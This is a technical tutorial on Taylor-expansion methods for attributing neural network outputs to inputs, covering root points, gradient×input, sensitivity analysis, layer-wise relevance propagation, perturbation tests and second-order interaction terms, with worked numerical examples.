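# Taylor decompositions for explaining neural network outputs: expansion order, root points and normalisation layers

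## What it means to decompose an output with a Taylor expansion

A Taylor decomposition explains one output of a neural network by dividing that output among the network's inputs. Suppose a network takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a score for the class "horse". The decomposition gives each pixel a number, called its attribution or relevance, that represents its share of the score. It calculates these numbers from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function using its value and derivatives at one chosen point. People use attributions mainly to check what a model relies on. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe a case in which attributions showed that an image classifier of an older type recognised horses mostly by a copyright tag. The classifier's accuracy had looked fine because many of the horse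 pictures carried the tag.

An attribution measures how much of an output is due to each input, whereas a derivative measures how the output would change if an input changed slightly. For a network that detects cars, the derivative shows which changes to the image would raise or lower the "car" score, while the attribution should show which parts of the image produced that score.

### From linear to nonlinear models

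The output of a linear model splits exactly into a constant and a contribution from each input. The model computes $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight on input $i$ and $b$ is a constant called the bias, so input $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$. For example, if $f = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ and both inputs are 1, the output is 1, to which $x_1$ contributes 3 and $x_2$ contributes −2. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies attributions to the way people walk, gives this transparency as a main reason scientists like linear models.

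Even this decomposition depends on conventions. The bias belongs to no input, and *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) spreads it equally over all of them. The product $w_i x_i$ also uses zero as the reference value for each input. With another reference value $\tilde x_i$, the contribution is $w_i(x_i - \tilde x_i)$, and the contributions add up to $f(x) - f(\tilde x)$ instead of $f(x)$. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), every method that divides an output into a sum needs such a reference, whether or not its users state it. Common choices are the zero vector, the population mean and a blurred copy of the image.

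A nonlinear function has no fixed weights. In the product $x_1 x_2$, the effect of $x_1$ depends on the value of $x_2$, and we can't determine from arithmetic alone how much of the product is due to each. But we can rewrite the function as a sum of simpler terms, most of which are easier to attribute to particular inputs, and keep track of the error.

### The expansion and its terms

Write $\tilde x$ for the expansion point, the point at which one evaluates the derivatives. The expansion of $f$ up to order $K$ is

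$$f(x) = f(\tilde x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde x)\,(x_i - \tilde x_i) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}(\tilde x)\,(x_i - \tilde x_i)(x_j - \tilde x_j) + \dots + \varepsilon_K .$$

The constant term $f(\tilde x)$ belongs to no input. Each first-order term contains a single input and belongs to it. The double sum holds the second-order terms. Terms with $i = j$ are squares that describe the curvature along one input, and they belong to that input. Terms with $i \neq j$ are interaction terms, which contain two different inputs and belong to neither alone. The remainder $\varepsilon_K$ is whatever the retained terms do not account for. If the expansion stops at first order, the remainder includes all the curvature and interactions.

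The same division holds at every order. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, label each term by a list of exponents $\kappa = (\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_n)$, one per input:

$$\frac{1}{\kappa_1! \cdots \kappa_n!}\; \frac{\partial^{\kappa_1 + \dots + \kappa_n} f}{\partial x_1^{\kappa_1} \cdots \partial x_n^{\kappa_n}}(\tilde x)\; (x_1 - \tilde x_1)^{\kappa_1} \cdots (x_n - \tilde x_n)^{\kappa_n} .$$

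The order of a term is the sum of its exponents. If only one exponent is above zero, the term can be attributed to a single input. If several are, the term is zero whenever any of the inputs involved equals its value at the expansion point. For example, a face detector could have a fourth-order term in eye, eye, nose and mouth, which contributes only when all of them are present.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) derives the rule that a one-input term goes wholly to that input from two requirements: an input on which a function does not depend gets zero, and the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(\tilde x)$. If a function depends on only one input, all the others get zero, so that input must get the whole difference. For a product of two inputs, the same requirements fix the total but not how to split it between them.

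For example, the function $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2^2 + x_1 x_2$ has the value $2 + 9 + 3 = 14$ at $(1, 3)$. In its Taylor expansion at the origin, the constant term is 0. The first-order terms are 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, because the slope along $x_2$ is zero at the origin. The second-order terms are the square, 9, which belongs to $x_2$, and the interaction, 3, which belongs to both inputs. A first-order explanation would therefore assign 2 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, even though $x_2$ matters most, and leave a remainder of 12.

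Real classifiers show the same blindness. Klute, Monsch and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting the predictions of neural network classification*, expand particle-physics classifiers to second order. In a toy experiment they trained networks to separate two clouds of points in the plane. In one version the two coordinates were uncorrelated within each cloud; in the other they correlated positively in one cloud and negatively in the other. The average size of the first-order coefficient for $x_1$ was 0.162 in the first version and 0.161 in the second, so first-order coefficients alone would hardly tell the two tasks apart. The coefficient for $x_1 x_2$ went from 0.072 to 0.181. (These are derivatives averaged over many data points, so they characterise the network as a whole and do not divide up any one output.)

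Adding higher-order terms does not guarantee a small remainder, though. Klute and colleagues assume that the series converges to the network's output, but it may not do so far from the expansion point. For example, the Taylor series around zero for tanh, the activation function in their toy network, converges only for arguments smaller than $\pi/2$ in absolute value.

The number of terms is also a practical obstacle. Particle physicists typically have a few tens of inputs, but an image of 28 by 56 pixels has 1,568, which gives 1,568 squared terms and 1,228,528 pairwise terms at second order alone. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) worked with images of that size in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They kept only the first-order terms because most of the others involve several pixels and are harder to redistribute.

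They also expanded at a root point, which is an expansion point with $f(\tilde x) = 0$. This removes the constant term, so that the whole output is available for division:

$$f(x) = \sum_i R_i + \varepsilon_1, \qquad R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde x)\,(x_i - \tilde x_i).$$

For a classifier that decides by the sign of $f$, Bach and colleagues also interpret the root as a state of maximal uncertainty, so the attributions explain what moved the classifier away from that state. For a network that detects buildings, a good root point would be nearly the same photograph with the building blurred out. Finding such a point is a separate problem, and the method used to find it changes the explanation.

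### Conservation and positivity

Montavon and colleagues want a heatmap, which displays each pixel's attribution at its place in the image, to have two properties. It is conservative if the attributions add up to the explained output, $\sum_i R_i = f(x)$, for every input $x$. It is positive if no attribution is below zero. They call a heatmap with both properties consistent. When $f(x) = 0$, a consistent heatmap must be blank, because it has no negative values to cancel positive ones.

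Conservation is a reasonable requirement because "share of the output" means little without it. Positivity is more of an assumption about the model. It fits a function that measures the amount of some object in a picture, if nothing in the picture counts as evidence against the object. But Bach and colleagues read a negative attribution as evidence against the class, and the linear model above justifiably violates positivity, since its −2 for $x_2$ lowers the output.

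An explanation can have both properties and still be wrong. Montavon and colleagues show this with two trivial heatmaps. One gives every pixel an equal share of the output, $R_i = f(x)/d$ for $d$ pixels, and the other gives the entire output to the first pixel and zero to the rest. They trained a network to output 100 when a 28-by-56 image contains a digit from 0 to 3 and 0 when it doesn't. When such a digit is present, the equal-shares heatmap assigns about 0.064 to each pixel, including the black background, while the other assigns 100 to a single pixel. Both heatmaps are consistent, because they sum to the output and contain no negative values, but neither depends on where the digit is.

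Bach and colleagues give a subtler counterexample, in which the attributions do depend on the inputs. It divides the output of a linear model in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For $3x_1 - 2x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1, this gives 0.6 to $x_1$ and 0.4 to $x_2$. The attributions sum to the output, but $x_2$ gets a positive attribution even though it lowers the output.

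Montavon and colleagues accept that no one can list every property a meaningful heatmap should have, and they leave the unlisted ones to the choice of algorithm. Unlike a heatmap that divides the output equally among the inputs, a Taylor heatmap is computed from the function's derivatives. How useful this is depends on the expansion point and the size of the remainder.

### Networks made of linear pieces

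Many of the networks in this literature use rectified linear units (ReLU). Such a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any given input, some neurons are on (positive output) and the others are off (zero output). As long as that pattern does not change, every layer acts as a linear map plus a constant, and so does the whole network. A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which the network has the same gradient. The network's function is continuous and piecewise linear, and its gradient changes only at the boundaries between these regions.

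Inside a linear region of such a function, all second derivatives are zero, so a first-order expansion is exact if the expansion point lies in the same region as the data point. If it lies in a different region, the expansion describes the wrong linear piece, and adding higher-order terms doesn't help because they are zero there too. On a crease between regions, the derivatives do not exist. Deng and colleagues avoid this by studying networks with softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, and treat the results as insight into the ReLU case.

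In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor, so the line from the data point to the origin stays in one linear region while the output shrinks to zero. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues choose a root point on that line, arbitrarily close to the origin. The first-order terms become $R_i = x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, with the derivative taken at the data point. This is gradient×input, and for these networks the terms sum exactly to the output. They do not in general. For the polynomial above, gradient×input gives 5 and 21, which sum to 26, while the output is 14.

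An exact decomposition can still be unstable. The tutorial's example is the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ for positive inputs, which a small bias-free ReLU network can compute. The attributions are 3 and 0 at $(3, 2.9)$, but 0 and 3 at $(2.9, 3)$. The output is 3 at both points and the inputs are close together, but they lie on opposite sides of the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the gradient jumps, so all the attribution moves from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

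### From wage gaps to relevance propagation

Economists used this method before machine-learning researchers did. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca published a way to split the wage gap between two groups into a part due to their different characteristics and a part due to differences in how the labour market rewards the same characteristics. Suppose group M averages 14 years of schooling and earns 2 for each year of schooling, while group F averages 12 years and earns 1.5 for each. Their average wages are 28 and 18. The difference in schooling explains $2 \times (14 - 12) = 4$ of the gap of 10, and the difference in rewards accounts for the remaining $(2 - 1.5) \times 12 = 6$. The explained part is a slope times a displacement, which is a first-order Taylor term with group F's average schooling as the expansion point.

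Bazen and Joutard (2013), in *The Taylor Decomposition*, made that connection explicit and used it to extend Oaxaca's method to nonlinear models. Their decomposition leaves a remainder, which they say is always present unless one picks an ad hoc or tautological basis. Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou (2016), in *An Oaxaca Decomposition for Nonlinear Models*, removed the remainder by averaging the slope along the straight line between the two group means instead of taking it at one end. Integrated Gradients, a well-known attribution method for neural networks, uses the same average.

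In 2015, Bach and colleagues proposed two ways to decompose the output of an image classifier: a first-order expansion at a root point, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which uses neither derivatives nor a root point. LRP starts by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to $f(x)$. Each neuron then passes its relevance back to the neurons that feed it. In the simplest rule, the shares are proportional to activation times weight, $a_j w_{jk}$, which is what neuron $j$ contributed to neuron $k$ in the forward pass. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives. Each neuron passes on all of its relevance, so the total stays equal to $f(x)$ down to the pixels. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by these constraints rather than by a particular formula, so many rules qualify, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) still says users should justify the rule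 they choose at each layer.

Montavon and colleagues joined the two routes later in 2015, in a paper that *Pattern Recognition* published in 2017. Their deep Taylor decomposition expands each neuron around its own root point, and the first-order terms match certain LRP rules. According to *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026), this derivation and the conservation property were the only justifications LRP had until that paper offered one based on optimisation. The names have since become less distinct. The Alan Turing Institute's reference entry *Taylor Decomposition* describes computing higher-order derivatives and tracing contributions back with LRP as one technique, although these are separate computations.

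### Faithfulness and the perturbation test

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the network's output depends on. Checking it requires running the network again on altered inputs, whereas adding up the attributions is enough to check conservation.

The usual way is a perturbation test, which for images goes by the name of pixel-flipping. Record the output, remove the input with the highest attribution (by painting a small patch black, say), record the output again, and continue until nothing is left. If the attribution picked out the right inputs, the output falls early and the area under the curve is small. With $d_k$ for the output after $k$ of $K$ removals, *LAYER* (2025), which explains a classifier for low back pain, computes the area as

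$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{d_{k-1} + d_k}{2}.$$

It also runs the test in reverse, adding the top-ranked parts to an empty image, where a large area is good.

The test can separate the trivial heatmaps from a sensible one. For $f = x_1 + 3x_2 + 6x_3$, with all inputs at 1 and removal setting an input to zero, the true contributions are 1, 3 and 6. They give the removal order $x_3, x_2, x_1$, outputs of 10, 4, 1 and 0, and an area of 3.33. Equal shares make the order random, for an average area of 5. Assigning the whole output to $x_1$ removes the least important input first and the other two in random order, for an average area of 6.17.

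Researchers still choose between methods this way. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) masks genes in order of their attribution and finds LRP the most faithful method on every architecture it evaluates. The outcome depends partly on how inputs are removed, as the 2017 tutorial warned. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* also points out that LRP divides up an output the network has already produced and does not predict what altering the inputs would do to it. The perturbation test measures the effect of such alterations. It also uses only the ranking of the attributions, so multiplying them all by ten leaves the area unchanged but violates conservation by a factor of ten.

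## Choosing the expansion point for a first-order explanation

A first-order explanation multiplies derivatives by displacements, so computing one requires choosing where to take the derivatives and which reference point to measure the displacements from. An ordinary Taylor expansion uses the same point for both, but some popular methods use two different points.

Take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2 + x_1^2$ at the data point $(2, 3)$, where the output is $6 + 4 = 10$. Its derivatives are $x_2 + 2x_1$ with respect to $x_1$ and $x_1$ with respect to $x_2$. Under every method the constant term, the attributions and the remainder add up to 10, but the methods divide the 10 very differently:

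| Method | Derivatives taken at | Displacement measured from | Attributions to $x_1$, $x_2$ | Constant term | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion at zero | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Expansion at another baseline | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 3, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient×input | (2, 3) | (0, 0) | 14, 6 | 0 | −10 |
| Sensitivity analysis | (2, 3) | (1.993, 2.998) | 0.049, 0.004 | 9.947 | about 0 |
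| Expansion at the nearest root | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 6, 0 | 0 | 4 |

### A fixed baseline

A baseline is a reference input that the user picks in advance, such as the zero vector. Expanding there shows how much of the change in output from the baseline to the data point can be predicted from the slopes at the baseline. In the example, both slopes are zero at the origin, so both attributions are zero and the entire output is in the remainder. At the baseline $(1, 1)$, the output is 2, the slopes are 3 and 1, and the displacements are 1 and 2. The attributions are therefore 3 and 2, the constant term is 2, and the remainder is 3.

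The origin is a root of this function, but expanding there explains nothing. The same can happen in a neural network. Montavon and colleagues introduce their method on one-layer ReLU networks whose biases are all zero or negative, which guarantees a root at the origin. But if the biases are strictly negative, every neuron is inactive at and near the origin, so the gradient there is zero and the expansion produces a blank heatmap for every image.

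The baseline also needs a sensible meaning. In their experiment with handwritten digits, Montavon and colleagues code black pixels as −0.5 and white pixels as 1.5, so the zero vector is a uniform dark grey picture. A method that measures displacement from zero can then give the black background a non-zero attribution, because black differs from the reference. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* points out that when scientific data are normalised to mean zero, the zero vector is the average state, and a variable close to its average rightly gets little attribution. Without normalisation, zero may be an arbitrary point on the scale. One remedy is to average the explanation over several baselines, so that one unusual baseline is less likely to determine the result. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) includes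 unbiased baseline selection among its three principles for a good attribution.

### Gradient×input

Sarpong and Commey describe gradient×input as an expansion around the origin, although their own formula takes the derivatives at the data point. The example shows that these are different methods, since one gives $(0, 0)$ and the other $(14, 6)$. Merz, Richman and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models with Marginal Attribution by Conditioning on Quantiles*, describe it more accurately. They expand at the data point and use the expansion to predict the output at zero:

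$$f(0) \approx f(x) - \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Moving $f(0)$ to the other side shows that the attributions approximate $f(x) - f(0)$. Gradient×input therefore gives the amount of output each input would account for if the function kept its slope at $x$ all the way to zero.

In the example, gradient×input assigns 14 to $x_1$ and 6 to $x_2$, for a total of 20, which is twice the output. The prediction for $f(0)$ is therefore $10 - 20 = -10$, but the true value is 0. The total is too large because gradient×input counts each term of a polynomial once for every factor in it. The product $x_1 x_2 = 6$ has two factors, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ each get the full 6. The square $x_1^2 = 4$ has $x_1$ as a factor twice, so $x_1$ gets another 8. If every term has $k$ factors, the attributions sum to $k$ times the output.

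ReLU networks without biases behave like the case $k = 1$, so the sum is exact for them. Sarpong and Commey's rule that gradient×input conserves the output only for linear functions is therefore too strict. But biases break conservation. A single neuron computing $\max(0, x - 1)$ outputs 2 at $x = 3$, while gradient×input gives 3 because it leaves out the bias of −1. FullGrad, a later method that Sarpong and Commey discuss, adds the contributions of the biases, and its total equals the output.

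Merz and colleagues use the size of the error to choose the reference point. They group data points by output level, average the attributions within each group, and compare the group's output with the output at the reference plus the sum of the averages. A good reference point keeps the difference small at every level. This requires a point somewhere in the middle of the data and a function that is close to linear around it. The method gives one reference point for the whole dataset, which suits tables of customer or patient data better than photographs, because an average image is rarely recognisable.

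Zero is a natural reference for estimating the effect of deleting something. In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) want to shorten the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the reasoning, they estimate how much the log-probability of the correct answer would fall if the model's internal state for that token were set to zero. Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the model for each token, so they expand the log-probability at the unaltered state and multiply the gradient by the state. This is gradient×input applied to an internal layer, and it scores every token with a single backward pass.

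They combine this score with an estimate of how much the token's state would help if the model had no written reasoning. They then remove the lowest-scoring tokens and fine-tune the model on the shortened reasoning. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics problems, this shortened the generated text by 21.3% and lowered accuracy by 2.4%, averaged over several pruning levels. TokenSkip, which relies on a separate scoring model, shortened it by 20.0% and lowered accuracy by 4.3%. These results support the combined ranking of the tokens. They are weaker evidence that the linear estimate gets the size of each drop right, since setting an internal state to zero is a large change.

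Gradient×input also fails where the function is flat. Moving an input to its present value may have raised the output a lot, but if the output has levelled off there, the derivative is close to zero and so is the attribution.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis scores each input by its squared derivative at the data point. Montavon and colleagues show that this too is a Taylor decomposition, with the expansion point infinitesimally close to the data. Take a small step of size $\delta$ from $x$ in the direction in which $f$ falls fastest, to the point $\xi = x - \delta \nabla f(x)$. If the gradient is constant over that distance, then

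$$f(x) = f(\xi) + \sum_i \delta \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 .$$

The remainder is zero, but almost all of the output stays in the constant term $f(\xi)$, which the method does not distribute. In the example, the derivatives at $(2, 3)$ are 7 and 2. With $\delta = 0.001$, the attributions are 0.049 and 0.004, and the constant term is 9.947 out of the total of 10. Users normally drop the factor $\delta$ and report the scores 49 and 4. Only the ratio between those scores is meaningful, because their total depends on an arbitrary step size.

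The scores show which inputs would change the output fastest, not which inputs produced it. In the example, $x_2$ gets less than 8% of the total sensitivity, but setting it to zero would cut the output from 10 to 4.

The difference matters most at a peak of the function, where the gradient is zero. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (2018) gives an example from anomaly detection, where a model scores how far a data point departs from normal data. A point midway between two clusters of normal data can be a local maximum of that score. Sensitivity analysis then assigns no importance to any variable, even though the point is more anomalous than everything around it.

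### The nearest root

Expanding at a root point removes the constant term, but most functions have many roots. Every point $(0, c)$ is a root of the example function. Expanding there gives $2c$ to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, so $x_1$ can receive any attribution, depending on the choice of $c$. The only reason to prefer the root $(0, 5)$ is that it conserves the output exactly, assigning 10 to $x_1$ and leaving no remainder.

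Montavon and colleagues therefore choose the root closest to the data point, which they define by a constrained minimisation:

$$\min_{\xi} \; \lVert \xi - x \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\xi) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \xi \in \mathcal{X},$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of permitted inputs, for example images whose pixels lie between black and white. The resulting explanation concerns the smallest change that would bring the output to zero, and how much each input takes part in it.

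For the example function, the nearest root to $(2, 3)$ is $(0, 3)$. The derivatives there are 3 and 0, and the displacements are 2 and 0, so $x_1$ gets 6 and $x_2$ gets 0. The root leaves $x_2$ at 3, which makes it part of the background. The 6 is the whole product $x_1 x_2$, now credited to $x_1$ alone. The missing 4 is the square $x_1^2$. Its slope is zero at $x_1 = 0$, so only a second-order term would recover it.

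When the data point has a positive output and $f$ is differentiable, the first-order terms at the nearest root are never negative. Suppose first that the root $\tilde x$ lies inside the permitted set. Since it is the closest point on the surface $f = 0$, the line from $\tilde x$ to $x$ meets that surface at a right angle. The gradient is also perpendicular to the surface, so $x - \tilde x = c\,\nabla f(\tilde x)$ for some number $c$, provided the gradient is not zero. Next, $f$ must be positive everywhere between $x$ and $\tilde x$, because another root on the way would be closer. The function therefore cannot fall as one leaves $\tilde x$ towards $x$, which means that $c$ is positive. Each attribution is then

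$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde x)\,(x_i - \tilde x_i) = c \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde x)\right)^2 \geq 0 .$$

If the gradient at the root is zero, all the attributions are zero. This happens whenever a differentiable function has no negative values, because each of its roots is then a minimum.

The argument uses only the geometry of the search, so positive attributions are not evidence that every input supported the output. For example, the linear model $3x_1 - 2x_2$ has the output 1 at $(1, 1)$, and its nearest root is $(10/13, 15/13)$. The attributions are $9/13$ (about 0.69) for $x_1$ and $4/13$ (about 0.31) for $x_2$. Both are positive and they sum to the output, but $x_2$ gets almost a third of the credit even though it lowers the output. It gets this credit because the smallest change that removes the output includes raising $x_2$.

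Finding the nearest root takes a lot of computation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that root points have no general formula and must be found by numerical optimisation. Each step evaluates the network and usually its gradient, and the search starts again for every image. By comparison, Gradient×input needs only one forward and one backward pass per image.

The search can also stop at the wrong root. The example function is zero on the lines $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = -x_2$. The point on the second line closest to $(2, 3)$ is $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which is about 3.5 away, while the nearest root overall is 2 away. A search that makes only small improvements can get stuck at $(-0.5, 0.5)$ because no nearby root is closer to the data. Expanding there gives −1.25 to each input and leaves a remainder of 12.5. Both inputs get the wrong sign, which can happen because the proof of positivity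 requires the nearest root overall. Sometimes there is no root at all, as with a classifier's softmax probability, which is always greater than zero.

### The digit experiment

Montavon and colleagues compared sensitivity analysis and nearest-root expansion on their detector for the digits 0 to 3, a network small enough to make searching for the nearest root practical. Each image showed two handwritten digits side by side, one of which was always a distractor from 4 to 9. The network had 400 hidden ReLU neurons with biases of zero or below, and its output was the sum of their activations. They trained it to output 100 for images with a target digit and 0 for the rest, instead of training it as a classifier, so that the total relevance would be about the same for every image with a target digit.

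For the nearest-root method, they relaxed the condition $f(\tilde x) = 0$ and took the closest point at which the output was below a tenth of its original value. They plotted the sum of the attributions against the output for many images. If a method conserves the output, all points lie on the diagonal.

Both methods put most of the relevance on the target digit. Sensitivity analysis gave very uneven heatmaps, with considerable relevance at the blank border of the image. Its scores do not divide up the output, so they cannot meaningfully conserve it. The nearest-root heatmaps were more selective and mostly positive, but they lost a large fraction of the output. Montavon and colleagues plot this loss but do not give an average.

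The structure of the network explains why relevance was lost. The constant term is at most a tenth of the output, so any loss beyond that must be in the remainder. The network is a sum of ReLU neurons, which makes it a convex function, and the tangent to a convex function never lies above it. A first-order expansion can therefore underestimate the output but never overestimate it. For example, a neuron that is off at the root and on at the data point adds to the output but not to the gradient at the root. Gradient×input would err in the opposite direction on this network. It follows the tangent from the data point down to zero, so its attributions would sum to at least the output.

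Convexity also makes the relaxed root easy to find, since there is only one nearest point and the search can't get stuck elsewhere. The loss therefore came from the first-order expansion itself rather than from the search. Adding a second layer of ReLU neurons removes this advantage. When Montavon and colleagues repeated the experiment on such a network, sensitivity analysis and nearest-root expansion both gave noisy and incomplete heatmaps, and the nearest-root attributions again summed to less than the output. For CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, two large image classifiers of the time, they considered root finding too computationally demanding to attempt.

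### Expanding a deep network directly

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) lists three reasons the method's developers gave for not expanding a deep network as a whole.

One problem is that a root can be too close to the input. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can completely change a classifier's output, and the nearest root may be such an adversarial image. For example, a linear detector might have 1,568 input pixels, each with a weight of 1 or −1, and an output of 10. Its nearest root changes every pixel by about 0.006, which is too little to see when pixel values range from −0.5 to 1.5. Every pixel then gets the same attribution, whatever the picture shows. This root solves the minimisation problem, but it doesn't resemble the photograph with the object removed.

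Another reason is that the search is non-convex, even in the two-input example above. A deep network may have very many false nearest roots, and a user has no simple way to check that the search has found the true nearest root.

The remaining reason is that the gradients of deep networks are noisy even when their outputs are accurate. Sixt and Landgraf quote this from the overview chapter *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019). For example, the function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its derivative swings between −9 and 11. A first-order attribution is proportional to a derivative, so it would change sign several times while the output barely moved.

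Sixt and Landgraf suggest that the more general problem is the size of the network's linear regions, since the expansion point has to lie in the same region as the data point. Outside that region nothing limits the error, because the gradient may be completely different. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the network's depth, which would leave only a small neighbourhood of the data point to choose from. This growth is a worst-case result, so it does not establish how large the regions of a particular trained network are. But the objection would apply even if the search took little computation and always found a root that looked sensible to a person.

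Sometimes the linear region containing the data point has no root. For example, a small ReLU network can compute $\min(x, 1)$, which rises with $x$ until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. The data point $x = 2$ lies in the flat region, where the output is always 1. The only root is at $x = 0$, in the other region, where the slope is 1. Expanding there gives $x$ an attribution of 2, which is twice the output. If the expansion point is instead in the data point's own region, $x$ gets an attribution of 0 and the whole output stays in the constant term.

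In ReLU networks without biases, moving from the data point towards the origin avoids this conflict because the line between them stays in one region, however narrow that region is. But moving along that line fades the entire image towards zero, including the background. A root that removes only the object generally lies off the line, so it is not guaranteed to be in the same region as the data point.

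## Computing second- and higher-order terms and dividing them among inputs

A first-order expansion leaves all curvature and interactions in the remainder, and second-order terms recover some of them. For the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2 + x_1^2$, the remainder of the second-order expansion is zero at every expansion point, because a quadratic has no terms above second order. But the attributions still depend on the choice of expansion point and on how one divides the interaction term between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

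### The second-order terms of the example

At the origin both slopes are zero, which is why both inputs had an attribution of zero in the first-order explanation of the output 10 at $(2, 3)$. The second derivative is 2 with respect to $x_1$ twice, 1 with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$, and 0 with respect to $x_2$ twice. The squared term is therefore $\frac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 2^2 = 4$, which goes entirely to $x_1$. The interaction term appears twice in the double sum, once in each order of the inputs, which cancels the factor of $\frac{1}{2}$ and leaves $1 \times 2 \times 3 = 6$. Splitting it equally gives attributions of $4 + 3 = 7$ for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$.

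A second-order correction brings gradient×input to the same answer. Merz and colleagues extend their expansion at the data point by one order. Writing $f_i$ and $f_{ij}$ for the first and second derivatives at $x$, and measuring displacements from zero, the result is

$$f(x) - f(0) \approx \sum_i \left( x_i f_i - \tfrac{1}{2} x_i^2 f_{ii} \right) - \sum_{i<j} x_i x_j f_{ij} .$$

The second-order terms have a minus sign because the expansion runs backwards, from the data point to zero. In the example, uncorrected gradient×input gives 14 and 6. Subtracting the square reduces 14 to 10. The interaction term, −6, corrects for counting the whole product $x_1 x_2$ towards both inputs. Splitting it equally takes 3 from each, leaving 7 and 3.

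Integrated gradients also gives 7 and 3. It multiplies each input's displacement by the average slope for that input along the straight line from the baseline to the data point. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the origin to $(2, 3)$, the slopes are $7\alpha$ and $2\alpha$, so their averages are 3.5 and 1. Multiplying these by 2 and 3 gives the attributions. The three calculations agree for every quadratic because its gradient changes at a constant rate along a straight line. For other functions they generally differ.

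Other reference points give other answers, even with nothing left out:

| Derivatives taken at | Displacement measured from | Constant term | First-order terms for $x_1$, $x_2$ | Squares for $x_1$, $x_2$ | Interaction | Attributions after an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 6 | 7, 3 |
| (2, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 | 14, 6 | −4, 0 | −6 | 7, 3 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 3, 2 | 1, 0 | 2 | 5, 3 |
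| (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 0 | 6, 0 | 4, 0 | 0 | 10, 0 |
| (0, 5) | (0, 5) | 0 | 10, 0 | 4, 0 | −4 | 12, −2 |

At the nearest root, $(0, 3)$, the second-order expansion adds the squared term missing from the first-order expansion, and $x_1$ gets the full 10. At the root $(0, 5)$, the first-order terms already sum to the output, but only because the second-order square and interaction terms cancel. Splitting the interaction equally between the inputs gives $x_2$ a negative attribution.

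Every row of the table adds up to exactly 10, so even a complete expansion still depends on the reference point. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. Integrated gradients gives each input a half when the baseline is $(0, 0)$, but gives them 0 and 1 when the baseline is $(1, 0)$. They regard both answers as valid because each explains a different change.

Adding higher-order terms also gives no attribution to an input that equals its reference value, because every term that contains the input is zero. This is why $x_2$ gets none when the reference is $(0, 3)$. Likewise, an expansion of any order around a black image gives no attribution to a black object in a photograph.

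### A general formula for dividing the terms

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, turned this kind of calculation into a general definition. They replace the network by its Taylor polynomial and attribute the polynomial. The 2020 paper treats seven existing methods this way, and a longer version from 2021 treats fourteen. In slightly condensed notation, the definition in the longer version by Deng and colleagues is

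$$a_i = T_i + \sum_{A \ni i} a_{i,A}, \qquad \sum_{i \in A} a_{i,A} = T_A .$$

Here $T_i$ is the sum of the terms of every order that contain only input $i$. $T_A$ is the sum of the interaction terms that contain exactly the inputs in the set $A$, and $a_{i,A}$ is the share of $T_A$ assigned to input $i$. The left-hand equation gives each input all of its own terms plus a share of every interaction that includes it. The right-hand equation requires the shares of the inputs in $A$ to sum to $T_A$, which leaves nothing for inputs outside $A$.

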